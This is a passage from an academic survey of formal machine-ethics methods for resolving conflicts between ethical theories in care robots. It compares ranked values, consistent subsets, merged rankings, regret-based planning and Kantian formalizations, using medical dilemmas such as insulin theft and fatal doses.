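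In this basic version every score is −1, 0 or 1, so the danger to Carla counts as much as Hal's urgent need. Badea allows finer scores, but even a slight advantage in a higher layer still outweighs everything in the layers below it.

A defeater, which is an exception attached to a rule, can resolve some of the same conflicts. "Give the best dose unless it would kill" removes the contradiction, but it leaves the dying patient with no dose unless somebody adds "in which case give the best dose that would not kill". Ten rules also form 45 pairs, and any pair might clash and need its own exception. The doctrine of double effect is a more general exception, but it requires a model of causes and intentions.

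### Keeping the conflict

The method of maximal consistent subsets leaves both conflicting rules in place. Suppose the robot has duties to give the fatal dose, not to kill, and to call the doctor. It can call the doctor and fulfil either of the other duties, but it cannot fulfil all three. The method therefore forms two groups, each containing the duty to call and one of the conflicting duties. Under the cautious version, the robot is bound only by what follows from both groups, which is the duty to call the doctor.

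Calling the doctor is sensible, but the method has also suspended the ban on killing. SDL defines any act that is not forbidden as permitted, so the robot may now kill the patient. Overseers who regard the ban as absolute could not accept a method that ranks it equally with other duties.

Robots also receive contradictory information. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) call for a program that weighs the arguments behind conflicting reports and lets later arguments defeat earlier ones. Such a program could settle a factual question, such as whether a patient is dying, but not the ethical question of whether to give a dying patient the fatal dose.

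### Two rankings in one logic

Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues, in *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*, put both theories into Horty's utilitarian logic of agency. They rank possible worlds twice, by deontological rules and by utility, and merge the results into one ethical ranking. They apply this to the intensive-care robots:

| Outcome | Deontological rank | Average utility |
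|---|---|---|
| H1 lives, drug on time | best | 0 |
| H1 lives, drug late | joint second | 1 |
| H1 killed, drug on time | joint second | 0.5 |
| H1 killed, drug late | worst | 1.5 |

By their formal definition, one world is ethically at least as good as another if *either* ranking puts it at least as high. The two rankings are exact opposites apart from the tie in the middle, so every world is at least as good as every other. Neither robot would then have a duty to do or avoid anything in the example.

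In practice, Baniasadi and colleagues make one ranking primary and use the other to break ties. With deontology first, the order from best to worst matches both the table and the 2006 ranking, but only by luck. The tie-breaker puts giving H2 a late painkiller above killing H1 because they gave saving money a higher utility than saving people who need organs. Most utilitarians would reverse those scores, which would rank killing H1 above the late painkiller.

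The tie-breaker also removes one of R2's duties. In Baniasadi and colleagues' version of the logic, one choice is better than another only if every world it leaves open is at least as good as every world the other leaves open. If R2 gives the drug on time but R1 kills H1, the resulting world ranks below the one in which H1 lives and the drug is late. So giving the drug on time is not the better choice under this definition, although they conclude that it is. With the deontological ranking alone, these two worlds tie and both robots keep their duties. Horty's own definition avoids the problem by comparing R2's choices separately for each action R1 might take.

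In another of their cases, a fire alarm goes off just as an elderly woman is due her medicine, but there is no other sign of fire. If deontology takes priority, the robot gives her the medicine before dealing with the alarm. They accept that a programmer could easily choose the opposite order.

### Letting the context decide

A robot can also change its values with the circumstances. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) gives each set of values a guard, which is a formula that is true when those values apply. In one example, a smart home assigns poor visibility a utility of −10 during the day and evening and 0 at night, and assigns switching off a light a utility of +1. Switching off the light would total −9 in the evening, so the home leaves it on, but +1 at night, so the home switches it off.

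If two guards can be true at once, they must give the same value to anything they both change. Suppose one guard sets the utility of drowsiness to 0 at night and another sets it to −3 for patients in palliative care. A palliative patient at night satisfies both guards, so a program can reject the pair before anyone installs it. The rule does not cover goals, so one context may add the goal that a patient sleeps while another adds the goal that the same patient stays alert.

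In Juno, the group's program, the guards change utilities, goals and who is affected, but the ethical principle stays the same. Switching to a different ethical theory would require another guard, and verdicts could then change abruptly. If utilitarian dosing began when a doctor recorded that a patient was dying, the robot might have to give a dose that was forbidden a minute earlier. Juno also treats unrecorded facts as false, so if the doctor made the entry late, the robot would apply the wrong theory until then.

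### Regret under several theories

Hospital staff may be unsure both which ethical theory is right and what a treatment will do. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) handle both kinds of uncertainty with an idea from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. For each possible outcome of a plan, they ask whether someone would look back and regret the decision.

An agent has grounds for regret under a theory if another plan could have led to a better outcome by that theory's standard and also had better prospects when the agent chose. A plan's *non-acceptability* is the probability of this regret, summed over all the theories. The planner picks the plan with the lowest total. People can also rank the theories. If a plan is better under a higher-ranked theory, the planner ignores objections to it based on lower-ranked ones.

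The test case is again Hal's insulin. In a short version, Hal's next delivery is two hours away and he has a 0.4 chance of surviving each hour without insulin, so his chance of surviving until the delivery is 0.16. If he steals Carla's insulin, Hal and Carla both survive with probability 0.6, exactly one dies with probability 0.3, and both die with probability 0.1. Each death has utility −10, so the expected utility is −8.4 for waiting and −5 for stealing.

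Give equal rank to utilitarianism and an absolute ban on theft, and compare only these two plans:

| Plan | Utilitarian regret | Regret about theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.84, if Hal dies | 0 | 0.84 |
| Steal now | 0, since stealing was the better bet | 1, whatever happens | 1 |

The planner selects waiting, so Hal will probably die. If utilitarianism ranks above the ban, it blocks the complaint about theft. The total for stealing then falls to 0, and Hal steals.

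Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on a longer version of the insulin problem, with a delivery due in 200 minutes and a risk that someone catches Hal. When concern for Carla ranked above concern for Hal, the planner chose a plan that put her at no risk. When the two concerns ranked equally, it chose a plan in which Hal stole the insulin, even after the researchers added a ban on theft with the same rank. The ban only raised the plan's non-acceptability from 0.109 to 0.237. The planner took less than a tenth of a second each time.

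This method has the advantage of always returning a plan. Kolker and colleagues point out that systems that treat a moral principle as a fixed constraint may find none. However, the method counts an absolute ban only in proportion to the chance of breaking it, so the ban hardly affects a plan for a theft that will probably fail. The totals also depend on how people list the theories, because a concern entered twice under different names counts twice.

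### Eight principles and three treatments

Most of these systems combine theories without showing where they conflict. *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) separates a theory of the good, which defines what is valuable, from a theory of the right, which defines what people may do. Both use the same models of events and causes, so a programmer can replace one part without changing the rest.

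They illustrate this with a doctor who can choose between three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease. For every 100 patients:

- Alpha cures 15 and kills 20.
- Beta cures 30 and kills 25.
- Gamma cures 50 and kills 30, but 30 of the cured survive only because they receive organs from the dead.

The doctor first measures the good by cures and deaths, and then by respect for each patient's right to life. These are the treatments that each principle permits:

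| Principle | Good as curing people | Good as respecting the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful acts | all three | all three |
| Least bad worst result | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits at least equal harms | Beta, Gamma | all three |
| Act utilitarianism | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism | all three | all three |
| Code against killing | none | none |
| Kant's ban on using people | none | none |
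| Double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

If the good is defined as curing people, no treatment is permitted by both act utilitarianism and double effect, so a hospital that required both would have no treatment it could choose. If the good is defined as respecting the right to life, both permit Alpha. Under this definition, a treatment gets credit for every patient it does not kill, even those it does not help, and Alpha kills the fewest. The conflict between the two theories therefore comes partly from a disagreement about what is valuable.

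Berreby and colleagues also note that some principles compare the options, while others judge each act separately and may forbid them all. Act utilitarianism always permits at least one option, but the code against killing forbids every treatment in this case. As they wrote it, the code would also forbid any operation that some patients do not survive.

### Does Kant survive translation?

In 2020, Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre published LogiKEy, which extends this modular approach to the logic itself. It translates various deontic logics into the higher-order logic of provers such as Isabelle, so people can test one ethical theory in several logics. A hospital could use it to check whether a set of combined rules stays consistent when the logic changes, but the hospital would still need formulas that state each theory correctly.

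Kantian ethics is a good test of this because its best-known principle mentions no particular acts. Kant's formula of universal law tells us to act only on a maxim that we could at the same time will to become a universal law. A faithful translation should produce Kant's verdicts without anyone entering them. Singh tested a version in Isabelle in 2022, and Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, presents another, in which a maxim has the form "I will do this for that purpose". The test has three steps:

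1. The agent wills a world in which everyone with that purpose acts in the same way.
2. The agent also wills to act on the maxim in that world.
3. If a contradiction follows, the maxim is impermissible.

One of Olson's proofs concerns Karli, who plans never to help anyone so that she can have more leisure. The proof assumes that everyone wants leisure and that nobody can stay alive without help. If everyone followed Karli's maxim, no one would help her and she would not be alive. But she has to be alive to will anything, so she wills a contradiction. The proof shows that her maxim is wrong without assuming a duty to help.

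A surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save the patient's life passes the test, because cutting would still save lives if every surgeon did it. A rule that forbade all harm would need an exception for surgery.

Other results are less faithful to Kant. Olson defines an act as obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. It follows that Karli ought to help someone *in order to have leisure*, which is not a Kantian motive. The definition also allows conflicting obligations. If neither wearing a blue apron nor leaving it off helps cure a patient, both maxims fail, because each assumes that the act brings about the cure. Wearing the apron and leaving it off are then both obligatory for that purpose.

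The test's verdict on mercy killing depends on how the maxim is worded. Take the maxim "I will give this patient a fatal dose in order to end the patient's pain". If everyone who wants to end someone's pain gives that person a fatal dose, even a doctor with a headache would be killed, which produces the same contradiction as in Karli's case. But if the purpose is "to end the unbearable pain of a dying patient", a healthy doctor is in no danger, the dose still achieves its purpose, and the maxim passes. Olson acknowledges that the test depends on a proper description of the act and that choosing one probably requires moral judgement. Overseers who want to ban mercy killing would do better to add an explicit rule than to rely on a prover to derive the ban from Kant's ethics.

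Translations of Kant's rule against treating people merely as means also conflict, even when they look faithful. The version by Berreby and colleagues forbids an action if it has any effect on people that is not its aim. It rules out all three treatments, but would permit them if the doctor aimed at every effect, including the deaths. Lindner and Bentzen instead require that anyone affected on the way to a goal also benefits from one of the goals. Their version permits Alpha and Beta, because the deaths in those cases contribute nothing to the cures, and forbids only Gamma.

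### Is it unprincipled to mix theories?

A strict utilitarian would object to the blend that Bringsjord and colleagues suggested, because its ban keeps a dying patient from getting the best dose. A strict deontologist might answer that the fatal dose should never have been scored. To both, a hospital that chooses doses on utilitarian grounds but takes its ban from deontology would seem to accept neither theory.

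One reply is that medicine has long combined theories in this way. Beauchamp and Childress offer four principles that do not reduce to one another, and few people would call a nurse inconsistent for comparing side effects when choosing a dose but refusing ever to kill. Each theory can also support the combination for its own reasons. A utilitarian may favour an absolute ban on killing because robots will sometimes wrongly classify a patient as hopeless. A deontologist who recognises a duty to relieve pain can use arithmetic to choose between permitted doses.

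Kim and colleagues go further and derive all three of their tests from the single idea that a reason justifying an act for one person justifies it for anyone in the same position. They consider the result one theory. But it uses utility only to choose between actions that have already passed the other tests, and utilitarians who regard utility as the only principle would not accept that.

The charge is fairer when people choose the blend to fit the verdict. Badea suggests using MARS to find which ranking of values leads to a desired outcome, and Baniasadi and colleagues advise users to choose which theory comes first according to their needs. Finding the ranking behind a verdict can help a hospital see what it has assumed. But if the hospital changes the ranking after every hard case, it can justify any dose. A principled blend needs a boundary that the hospital sets in advance and can defend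 with reasons, such as the risk of misjudging which patients are hopeless.

Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of theories to owners, regulators and the people affected. Those people might notice that the two rules suggested in 2006 cover how much good a dose does and whether it kills, but not what the dying patient wants.
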